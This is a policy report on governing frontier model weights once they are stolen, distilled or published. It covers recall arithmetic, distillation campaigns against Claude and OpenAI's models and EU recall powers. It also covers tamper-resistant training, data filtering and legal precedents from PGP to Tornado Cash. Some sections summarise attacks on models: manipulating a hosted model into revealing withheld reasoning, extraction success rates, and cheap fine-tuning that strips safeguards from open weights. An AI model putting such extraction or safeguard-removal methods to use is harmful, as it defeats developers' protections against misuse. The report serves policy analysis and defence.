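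A developer can make stealing a model much slower by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, copying 2 terabytes would take more than 18 days, which gives the security staff a good chance to notice. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in 2025. A government could require every frontier developer to use them, but they help only while the developer holds the only copies.

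If everyone who has the 500-gigabyte file keeps sending it to one new person at a time, the number of copies doubles every 67 minutes and passes 1,000 in about 11 hours. Real copying is less regular, and few people have a use for such a large file. Even so, officials would start late if they were notified only at the end of the 72 hours that New York's RAISE Act allows for incident reports.

Now suppose officials try to delete 1,000 copies and have a 99% chance of success with each, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is

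0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten copies survive. The table gives the chance of deleting every copy for other numbers of copies and other success rates.

| Copies | 99% success with each | 99.9% success with each | 99.99% success with each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

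The assumption of independence is unrealistic. Copies on the same website disappear together, which helps officials. But the people who hide their copies most carefully probably include those officials most want to stop, and any surviving copy can be copied again. Deleting 990 of 1,000 copies would still make the model harder for casual users to find, but a determined group would need to find only one of the remaining ten.

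A full recall is realistic only when the developer discovers a theft while the thief still has few copies. If officials have a 99% chance of getting each copy, they have about a 90% chance of getting all of them when there are ten. That seems a good reason to require developers to report stolen weights within hours. Such a rule would not help officials recall a popular model that the developer published on purpose.

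### Distillation in 2026

Distillation is a normal technique. Toner gives the example of Google, which distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers a faster and cheaper option. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned about this practice in September 2026, while stressing that the technique itself is legitimate, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

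The largest figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), in which the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

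In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore can't rely on counting each customer's requests, so it looks for similar requests, shared payment methods and matching timing across many accounts. Banning accounts one at a time doesn't help much, because one reseller of access was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

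OpenAI's figures are smaller, but they show how quickly a campaign can grow. The company first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and by 28 July, when it stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI attributed the core of the operation to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) pointed out. The operators wanted "protected reasoning", OpenAI's term for the notes a model writes while working through a task, which the company withholds from customers. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, they obtained it by manipulating the model, without breaking into a database.

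By November OpenAI was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. It also reports that the rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. To get the same amount of material, an attacker would now need about 270 times as many attempts when targeting earlier requests, or about 25 times as many when targeting the current one, and extra attempts are easier to notice. The tests cover only attacks that OpenAI's automated testers came up with, so a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

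All of these numbers come from companies that want the government to act against their competitors. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, counts at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts across Anthropic's accusations, and warns that nobody outside the company has verified them.

### What the recipient of a distilled model gets

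Distillation gives the recipient training data. Toner told the Senate that nobody can steal a whole model this way, because distillation is only one part of a larger training process. A rough calculation supports this. If each of Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 58 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the 15 trillion that a developer might use to train a large model. The recipient still has to do the rest of the training with its own chips and staff. But those tokens are unusually valuable, because they show a strong model working through programming and research tasks that few people have written out step by step. An internal OpenAI study found that models trained on exact reasoning generally did better on hacking tests than models trained on summaries of it.

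Distilling a model does not copy its weights or its safeguards. A hosted model's classifiers run on the original developer's servers, and the new model won't refuse dangerous requests unless its own developer trains it to. According to ASIS International, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in an April memo that distillation also lets foreign developers deliberately strip out security measures.

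It is still unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Dario Amodei wrote in the July post for Anthropic that it can bring them to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. Toner thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, citing innovation at Chinese companies and other ways of acquiring secrets. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP later put Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. That gap is small, but benchmark scores can't show how much of a model's ability came from distillation.

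A government has few ways to undo distillation. Closing a competitor's account stops it from collecting more answers, but it keeps the answers it already has. Nobody can identify which of the new model's weights came from those answers, so a court could not simply order the company to delete those weights. American export law doesn't clearly apply either. Business customers send requests to a model through an interface called an API, and Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, told Fortune (2026) that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model." Copying a competitor's training data this way might count as stealing a trade secret, but so far the clearest violation is of the American companies' terms of service.

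Prevention is more promising. Governments could help companies share signs of an attack, and could require identity checks for customers who send very large numbers of requests. Toner warns that strict measures would also flag legitimate customers and could draw attention away from the theft of weights, which would give a competitor far more than distillation does. If a company that has distilled a model publishes the result, as Moonshot does with its own models, officials face the same difficulty as with any other published model, and the American company whose answers were used to train it has no authority over the copies.

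### Other controls that disappear

**Updates.** The developer of a published model can offer a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Well-meaning users may skip it because they would have to repeat any fine-tuning, and users who want the flaw have no reason to install it.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open-Access AI* that open models are less like open-source software than their supporters often suggest. Outsiders find and fix many faults in open-source software. A programmer can trace a bug to a line of code and send the project a correction. With published weights but no training data, outsiders can see that a model behaves badly but often can't tell why, and may have to wait for the developer to retrain it.

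**Usage logs.** After an attack, investigators can ask the developer of a hosted model who used it and for what. If the attacker ran a copy on private hardware, the only logs are those the attacker chose to keep. Governments also lose information about ordinary use. OpenAI can count the hours its agents spend on research, but no one can count them across all copies of Kimi K3, so officials could not tell whether people were using those copies to build better models.

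**Bans on particular users.** OpenAI can close tens of thousands of accounts in a week, but people who run a downloaded copy of a model don't need an account with its developer. The developer can forbid certain uses in the licence, as Meta did with Llama 3.2, and sue people who break the terms if it can find them. Licence terms didn't prevent "BadLlama", a version of Meta's model without its safeguards. According to Nobel and colleagues, by 2024 a determined person could remove such safeguards for less than $200.

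### What an EU recall order could achieve

Article 93 of the EU AI Act contains the strongest formal power to recall a model. The European Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider and make any resulting promises binding. It has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

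For a hosted model, this would work much like the Commerce Department's letter about Fable and Mythos, but only for the European market. The provider would stop serving European customers, and ordinary use of the model there would end the same day.

Article 93 applies to providers, and most people with copies of a published model are not providers. The Commission could make the developer take down its official download page, end its agreements with European hosting companies and tell users to delete their files. But it could not use the article to make those users delete them, whether they live inside or outside the EU. Someone who fine-tunes a published model can also become a provider, but under the Commission's guidelines this normally requires more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and hardly any fine-tuning comes close to that.

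The Act defines recall for an AI *system*, but not for a model. Recalling a system means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. These steps are practical for a product with known customers, but once a model's weights are released, the provider has no list of the people who downloaded them. A recall order would probably have most effect on established companies, which don't want to build products on a model that the Commission has declared unsafe. It would help if the danger came from careless use by businesses, but not if it came from criminals.

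The Commission also has limited power over foreign developers. It can fine a Chinese company, but one with no assets or significant sales in Europe may ignore the fine.

The Commission could do much more under Article 93 between a model's hosted release and the publication of its weights. Once a developer sells access to a model in Europe, the model is on the European market, so the Commission could in principle restrict it before anyone can download the weights. Moonshot hosted K3 for eleven days before publishing it, which is very little time for the Commission to evaluate a model, hear the provider and write an order that would survive a court challenge. A minimum hosting period of a few months would make Article 93 far more useful, because an order issued during that time would cover every copy in existence.

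### Training a model to resist tampering

Any protection a published model has must be in the file when people download it. One approach is to train the finished model so that later fine-tuning doesn't easily restore a dangerous ability. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates many attempts to fine-tune the model for a harmful purpose and then adjusts the weights so that the attempts fail. They reported that the safeguards on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

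Later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues repeated the tests on TAR and another method. They found that a safeguard that had seemed to hold could fail after even small changes to how they ran a test, and concluded that it is very easy to overestimate how durable such safeguards are. "Unlearning", which tries to erase particular knowledge from a finished model, mostly hides that knowledge, and Tse and colleagues report that very small amounts of further training have defeated the best methods.

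Part of the difficulty is that researchers have tested their methods in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) describes "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in the field and offers a common set of tests, covering nine kinds of tampering and 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. A regulator could require developers to pass similar tests before publication, with an independent tester choosing the attacks and stating how much computing each one used. The regulator would have good reason to refuse permission if a model failed, but a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety, because people will go on inventing attacks for as long as copies exist, and nobody can strengthen the copies in response.

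### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and the research group EleutherAI, tested whether a model never trained on dangerous material is harder to misuse. They removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and a small AI model then selected which of them to remove.

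Models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and they did no worse in unrelated subjects. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had struggled to last more than a few dozen steps. This is the best published evidence that a safeguard can survive in the copies, and University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025) calls the result a major advance.

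But the attacks in these tests were small. By the formula for training compute, 300 million tokens on a 6.9-billion-parameter model come to

6 × 6.9 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^8 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

which takes one H100 chip about nine hours. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can defeat an individual with little money. It leaves open what would happen if a government or a well-funded group spent a thousand times as much.

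A model trained on filtered data may also be able to look up what it never learned, because current models routinely search the web. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that filtering may still help, since human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field and the same may be true of models. As of that paper, nobody had tested this directly in large models. Until someone does, a regulator should probably assume that filtering makes a model less helpful to an attacker, but by an unknown amount.

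OpenAI removed some material on biological and other weapons from the training data for gpt-oss, but the larger version still nearly matched the company's best hosted model on practical biology. Officials therefore learn little from knowing that a developer filtered its data unless they also know what it removed.

Training data has to be filtered before training, so if a rule first applies at publication, a developer that fails it may have to retrain the model from scratch. A government could instead require developers to disclose, before training starts, any plan to publish a frontier model. The developer would keep a record of its filter, and inspectors could search a sample of the remaining data for material the filter should have removed. They could then test the finished model with web search on, because people will use it that way.

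### Removable modules

Filtering gives everyone the same reduced model, including vaccine researchers who need the missing knowledge. To serve them, a developer would have to train a second model, which is very expensive at the frontier. Anthropic and the American software company AE Studio have developed a possible solution called GRAM. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to confine dangerous knowledge to parts of the model that a developer can switch on or off.

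GRAM adds extra neurons (small processing units) to every layer of the model and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. When it trains on a virology text, it can use its general knowledge to predict the words, but only the virology module changes. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in that module, which the developer can delete afterwards. The main experiment used four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Each could be on or off, so one training run produced 2^4 = 16 possible models.

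Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and it did not harm the model's other performance. GRAM was also about as resistant as filtering to attempts to restore the knowledge with a small amount of malicious data. The difference between having a module on and off grew with model size across seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. This is encouraging because many safety techniques have looked good only on small models.

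Even so, Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest of these models. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text about each subject, not whether they could help someone carry out a dangerous task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any product and may never do so.

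If the method works at full size, a regulator could let a developer publish the model without the sensitive modules, provided the developer kept the complete version on its own servers for vetted users. Developers might accept this more readily than a ban, because they could charge for the complete version. Officials would need to check that the knowledge was gone from the published version, using the same hostile tests as for the other methods. They would also need to require strong security, since a thief who took the complete file would get all the modules.

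Other proposals are further from use. Tse and colleagues mention research on safeguards with mathematical guarantees, which nobody has yet demonstrated on a frontier model. *Beyond the Binary* describes safeguards built into a model's design as promising but early-stage, and notes that even heavily protected hosted models can be jailbroken. A developer's promise to use such methods should therefore carry little weight when deciding whether to allow publication now.

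None of these experiments tried to remove the ability to do AI research, which a government worried about self-improvement would care about most. Virology is a fairly separate subject, and a model can be very useful without knowing much about it, but AI research draws on programming, mathematics and experiment planning, which are the main things customers want from an open-weight model. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. A developer could perhaps leave out recent papers on how to train language models, but a model that programs well and can search the web would find most of them again. For now, a government that doesn't want copies of a model to do AI research has to prevent the weights from being published.

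## What earlier attempts to control copied software achieved

Governments tried to control copied files long before anyone published a large AI model. The best-known American cases involve encryption programs, a tool for unlocking DVDs, designs for 3D-printed guns and a program that hides cryptocurrency payments. In all four cases, anyone who wants the files can still find them. The authorities often got something else they wanted, though how much varied widely.

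### Encryption code and the export rules

Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. In the early 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Officials worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence agencies.

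In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The federal government spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had broken US export rules, and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. The rules came to cover source code on a disk or a website but generally not in a printed book, so Zimmermann's company exported PGP's source code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

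Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a smaller program, Snuffle, whose code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code and, at first, an academic paper describing the method. Bernstein sued. Fletcher (1999) ruled in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, for two of the three appeals judges, that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, before a computer translates it into "object code" that it can run. Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations.

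The export rule was therefore a "prior restraint", a requirement to get permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review a refusal. They had 90 days to decide, but could avoid the deadline by referring the application to the President.

FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy But Not Gone* (1999) warned within days of the ruling that it might not remain the law, and the appeals court soon withdrew it to rehear the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the licensing, began to let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government, and the rehearing never took place.

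The controls had failed to contain PGP, but they had a large effect on commercial products. Officials readily approved exports of software with 40-bit keys, so Netscape gave most foreign customers a browser with 40-bit keys while Americans could get one with 128-bit keys. A computer that tests a million keys a second can try every 40-bit key in

2^40 ÷ 10^6 ≈ 1.1 million seconds

or about 13 days. Trying every 128-bit key at that speed would take about 10^25 years. For several years, therefore, many people outside the United States had encryption that a determined government could break, simply because they used what came with the browser. Anyone who took the trouble to install PGP did not have this weakness.

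The policy also did some damage. Fletcher cites a National Research Council report in which software companies said they had reason not to criticise the export rules publicly, because they needed licences from the same officials. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules changed, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption, which let attackers trick modern browsers into using it.

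### DeCSS and the DVD industry

Film studios scrambled their DVDs with a system called CSS, and only licensed players had the keys. In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, posted DeCSS, a program that removed the scrambling. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids distributing such tools and lets copyright owners sue, so the studios did most of the enforcement themselves.

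In January 2000 the film studios sued Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine *2600* had put DeCSS on its website. A federal court ordered Corley to remove the program and later barred the magazine from linking to other sites that offered it. Supporters responded by posting copies on hundreds of other websites and printing the code on T-shirts. In a separate case in California, the industry won an injunction on the ground that the code revealed a trade secret. An appeals court overturned the injunction in 2004 because so many people already had the code that the information was no longer secret.

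Corley lost on appeal in 2001. The court accepted that programmers communicate through code, both source code and object code. But the law restricted DeCSS because of what it could make a computer do, which the court did not regard as speech. The court therefore applied "intermediate scrutiny" and upheld the order against Corley. Under this test, a rule can stand if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict much more speech than it needs to.

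The industry never regained control of the file, but it kept control of most products sold in shops. When the software company RealNetworks began selling a program for copying DVDs to a computer in 2008, a court stopped the sales within days. Another company, 321 Studios, had closed in 2004 after losing similar cases. Free software could still play and copy DVDs, but several major versions of Linux left the decryption component out of their standard installation, so users had to find it themselves.

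It is much less clear that this reduced piracy. Once one person had used DeCSS to copy a film, others could download the copy without needing the program.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013, the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department ordered it to take them down under the arms-export regulations that had once covered PGP, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times. The company sued, and the federal government agreed in a 2018 settlement to let it publish. The dispute then moved to the states, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes.

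New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing gun files for New Jersey residents by 1 August 2018. The company took the files off its website in time, and for the next few months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In November the state made it a crime to give such files to anyone in New Jersey who isn't a licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed began publishing online again in 2020, but now screens visitors and refuses anyone outside the United States and people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. The state has therefore changed how the company distributes its files, though people the company turns away can look for them elsewhere. The company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), say in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that files have been downloaded from its own site millions of times.

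In February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the company's challenge to New Jersey's rules. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment does not protect code that is purely functional, with no expressive purpose, use or intent. The court did not decide whether gun files fit that description. The company had said too little about what each file contained and how people used it, and declined a chance to add more. Blackman and Flores have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. New Jersey initially chose not to respond, but filed its opposition on 25 November after the court requested a response, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The justices have not yet said whether they will hear the case.

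Lawmakers have also regulated the guns themselves. The New Jersey law that restricts the files also makes it a crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence. New Jersey and New York generally forbid people to possess guns without serial numbers. A 2022 federal rule required serial numbers and background checks for many kits of gun parts, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025. Police can seize an illegal gun and charge its owner no matter where the design came from, but they have to find the gun first, and a plastic pistol without a serial number is hard to trace.

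### Tornado Cash

Payments in most cryptocurrencies are public, so anyone can follow money from one address to another. With Tornado Cash, users pay into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, so an observer can't easily match deposits to withdrawals. The pools are "smart contracts", programs that run on a blockchain, which is a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. In 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change the main contracts, so nobody can edit them or switch them off.

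According to the law firm Steptoe, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to use. Its smart contracts kept running, but companies that connect users to the blockchain quickly blocked access to them, and GitHub took the code offline for several weeks. The tracing firm Chainalysis found that deposits fell by about two-thirds in the first month. Some criminals kept using the service, and North Korean hackers appeared to have returned to it by 2024.

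Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court decided in their favour (Willett, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*). The sanctions law lets the Treasury block foreign "property", and the court held that a program nobody can own or control isn't property. The trial judge had compared Tornado Cash's contracts to a vending machine, which also does business without a person present. The appeals court replied that a vending machine has an owner (Venable, *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*, 2025). The Treasury did not appeal and removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

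The ruling was narrow. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the Treasury stressed that it concerned only contracts that can't be changed, and the court did not decide whether officials could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation. Congress could also give the Treasury broader powers. But the ruling suggests that existing sanctions law may not work against a published model, since nobody controls all the copies of a model either.

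Prosecutors have had more success with the three founders. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering, finding that he had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that criminals' money was passing through the system (Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*). He has appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Prosecutors want to retry Storm on those charges, and The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge must still rule on a request for acquittal. DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions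 on Tornado Cash* notes that the third founder, Roman Semenov, stayed on the sanctions list after the software came off it.

Software developers have objected, as in DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, that these cases punish people for what strangers did with their code. That is a fair worry about the Dutch reasoning, because almost anyone who writes a privacy tool knows that some criminals will use it. The American case is partly different because prosecutors also relied on what the founders kept doing, such as running the website most people used to reach the contracts. On that theory, a company that published a model and then had nothing more to do with it would be harder to charge than one that also hosted it for paying customers.

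### How much the controls deserve credit for

None of these controls removed the file, mainly because they came too late. The State Department acted against the Liberator within days, and the studios got an order against DeCSS in about three months, but copies of both were already circulating. The public fights probably led to more copies, because people set up mirror sites in protest. The four cases are a slightly unfair sample, since a file that its author quietly deleted before anybody cared would not have led to a famous lawsuit. Removal may therefore succeed more often than these cases suggest, but a dangerous frontier model would be well known, as these files were.

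The best evidence that controls delayed ordinary use comes from encryption. Netscape had browsers with strong and weak encryption at the same time, and most foreigners got the weak one because of the export rules. The DVD evidence is nearly as good, because courts stopped particular products that companies were already selling. Deposits to Tornado Cash dropped right after the sanctions, so the sanctions were the likely cause. The gun files are a poor test, because printing guns might have caught on slowly under any law. Few people both own a 3D printer and want a single-shot plastic pistol.

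Governments also pursued people they could identify, with mixed results. Zimmermann faced no charges and Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice, but Pertsev and Storm fared worse. Legal threats often worked without a conviction. For example, Defense Distributed took its files down within a week of New Jersey's letter. But the people officials can identify are usually the first publishers, and by the time a court deals with them, other people have copies.

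This record is less encouraging if the aim is to stop a few determined users. The export rules weakened encryption most for people who never thought about it, and least for the foreign armies and careful criminals who had prompted the rules. A group that wants to use a published model to build a better one would probably be more like those armies and criminals.

### Where model weights differ

The weights of the strongest published models are easier to control than DeCSS was. DeCSS ran on any home computer, but these models are so large that most people have to use them through a hosting company, which has the same reasons to obey the law as Netscape did. This advantage shrinks as computing gets cheaper, and it does not apply to small models.

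The other difference is that very few groups can make a frontier model, while a student could write Snuffle and a teenager could help write DeCSS. So even if a government can't recall one model, it may still be able to prevent the next. Nobel and colleagues point out that anyone with a program's source code can "fork" it, meaning develop it in a new direction without the original authors. Apple, for example, built the core of its Mac operating system partly on code that others had published. But people who have a model's weights without its training data can only fine-tune the model, not rebuild it with a different design. Nobel and colleagues compare rebuilding it to working out a cake's ingredients and baking method from the finished cake.

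On this argument, a published model should slowly go out of date once its developer stops releasing new ones. That would make models easier to control than PGP, the encryption software that volunteers abroad could keep developing from its source code. But it helps only if all the capable developers stop. In July 2026, users of GLM-5.2 didn't have to improve it themselves, because another developer, Moonshot, published Kimi K3.

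Weights are harder to control than the earlier software in another respect, because a model works just as well when only one group has it. Encrypted email is useful only if the people you write to can decrypt it, and Tornado Cash hides a payment well only if many other people use the same pool. Scaring away law-abiding users therefore made both programs less useful to everyone else, including criminals. Keeping a dangerous model out of lawful commerce would reduce the number of people who use it, but would not make it less useful to the rest.

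### Whether weights are protected speech

American courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects publishing a model's weights. If it doesn't, Congress could require a licence to publish them, as long as the requirement had some reasonable purpose. If it does, the law would face at least intermediate scrutiny, and the licence requirement could fail as a prior restraint, as the encryption rules did in Bernstein's case.

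The argument for First Amendment protection starts from the fact that researchers publish weights partly to communicate with other researchers, who study them, test claims about them and build on them. Fletcher rejected the idea that "one drop" of direct functionality could strip an expressive work of protection. The court in Corley's case extended protection to object code passed between programmers, although people find it very hard to read. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court went further and held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Blackman and Flores want the Supreme Court to follow that approach. They think the function of code should affect how strictly a court reviews a rule, but not whether the First Amendment applies.

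The argument against protecting weights as speech is that they express nothing a person can understand. Bernstein wrote every line of Snuffle to make a point, including a political one that the export rules were absurd. Nobody writes weights that way, and most people who download them want to run the model. Fletcher expressly left open whether even object code was expressive enough for the ruling to apply. A developer could also still publish a paper explaining how it built the model, although Fletcher did not accept that having another way to express an idea excuses a prior restraint.

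Krause's test could favour either side. Under it, a judge considers the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates, if anything. A university that published a small model so that others could study how it represents grammar would have a strong case on every factor. A company that published a frontier model mainly so that businesses could run it would have a weaker one, even though both models are the same kind of file. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concludes that technology companies now have a better chance of protection, but that it will depend on how expressive a judge finds their code. Opponents of a national law could also choose where to sue, and would presumably prefer a court that follows *Junger*.

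Some restrictions could survive even if courts treated weights as speech. The courts that protected code in *Junger* and Corley's case both applied intermediate scrutiny, and the DVD law survived it. The government could similarly defend a rule that applied only to models with a measured ability to help people attack networks or build weapons, because the rule would target what the file can do. A ban on publishing all large models would be harder to defend, since it would cover many harmless ones.

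Procedure may matter just as much. Fletcher relied on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court set three conditions for licensing schemes that restrict speech. The restraint must be short and fixed in length, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the government must go to court and prove its case to stop publication. A fixed testing period with public criteria and a prompt hearing before a judge could meet these conditions. If the administration's voluntary review became compulsory, its secret criteria would be a serious weakness, because officials would again have very wide discretion.

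A government would find it harder to block one particular model on national-security grounds. Fletcher quotes the standard for blocking publication, which is that it must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. Tests of a model usually produce probabilities, such as one successful attack in ten attempts, and a judge might well find that too uncertain.

The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a company such as Moonshot probably could not use the First Amendment to defend publishing its models from China. But Americans have some right to receive foreign speech. In 1965 the court struck down a law that made the post office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. If weights are speech, Americans who wanted to download Moonshot's Kimi K3 could bring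 a similar challenge to a law that stopped them.

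## Rules for those who host, use or possess a published model

Most Americans who use Kimi K3 would still do so through companies that officials can easily find, even if a law against downloading the model failed in court. A download site stores the file, a hosting company runs it for customers, and other businesses build products on it. All of them have addresses and bank accounts, and something to lose if they break the law. Rules for these companies can change who uses the model and how openly, even though they can't remove the file.

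### Who the law can still reach

The table goes from the easiest to reach to the hardest.

| Who | How visible they are | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that run the model for customers | They advertise the model and can see each request | Their whole business |
| Cloud companies that rent out chips | Officials know them, and they know who pays, but not usually what the customer runs | Large contracts and supplies of new chips |
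| Download sites | Anyone can see what they offer | Their other users, if a court shuts them |
| Businesses that build products on the model | The product is public, but the model inside it often isn't | Customers, government contracts and reputation |
| People who run a copy on their own machine | Almost invisible | Their freedom, if the police find them |

Download sites would probably obey an order, but a torrent can replace them, as it did for LLaMA. Hosting companies are harder to replace when the model is large. K3 needs about 20 H100 chips, and servers usually hold eight, so someone who wants to run it without a host needs three servers. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, this costs

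24 × $3 × 24 hours × 30 days ≈ $52,000 a month

A hosting company's customers pay only for the requests they send, perhaps a few dollars a day for light use. Rules for hosts can therefore affect nearly everyone who uses K3, though not people who use small models.

### What Washington considered and what it adopted

In 2025, the Trump administration considered four ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, and also drafted rules under its powers to protect supply chains. The National Security Agency and the White House cybersecurity office considered a public warning. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed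 the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who wanted light regulation stopped all four. By the time K3 appeared in July 2026, some of those officials had left, and the ideas came back.

| Measure | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pentagon ban on AI from DeepSeek and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Law since December 2025 |
| Removal of DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems | Law since December 2025 |
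| Removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems | Ordered in July 2026, published in October |
| Pentagon ban on models derived from Chinese ones | In the Senate's 2027 defence bill, not law |
| Government-wide ban on buying Chinese AI | In at least two bills, neither of them law |
| Entity List designation for distilling or publishing models | Not adopted |
| Liability for companies that host Chinese models | Not adopted |
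| Official warning against using Chinese models | Not adopted, although agencies warned about distillation in September |

The government has therefore restricted what it buys itself and left private companies free to use what they like.

**Procurement bans.** The Pentagon's ban names DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, but also covers AI from certain countries, with waivers for research and some security work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The law firm Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) adds that the ban covers any company based in China, which would include Moonshot, and that it applies to contractors as well as to the department.

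Officials can't easily tell which model is inside a product, since a supplier can rename the file. But Freshfields expects that contractors will have to certify their compliance, and a false certificate could violate the False Claims Act. Under that law, a contractor can owe three times what the government lost, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive a share of the money. The engineers who built the product know which model they used, so they can probably expose a violation more easily than any inspector.

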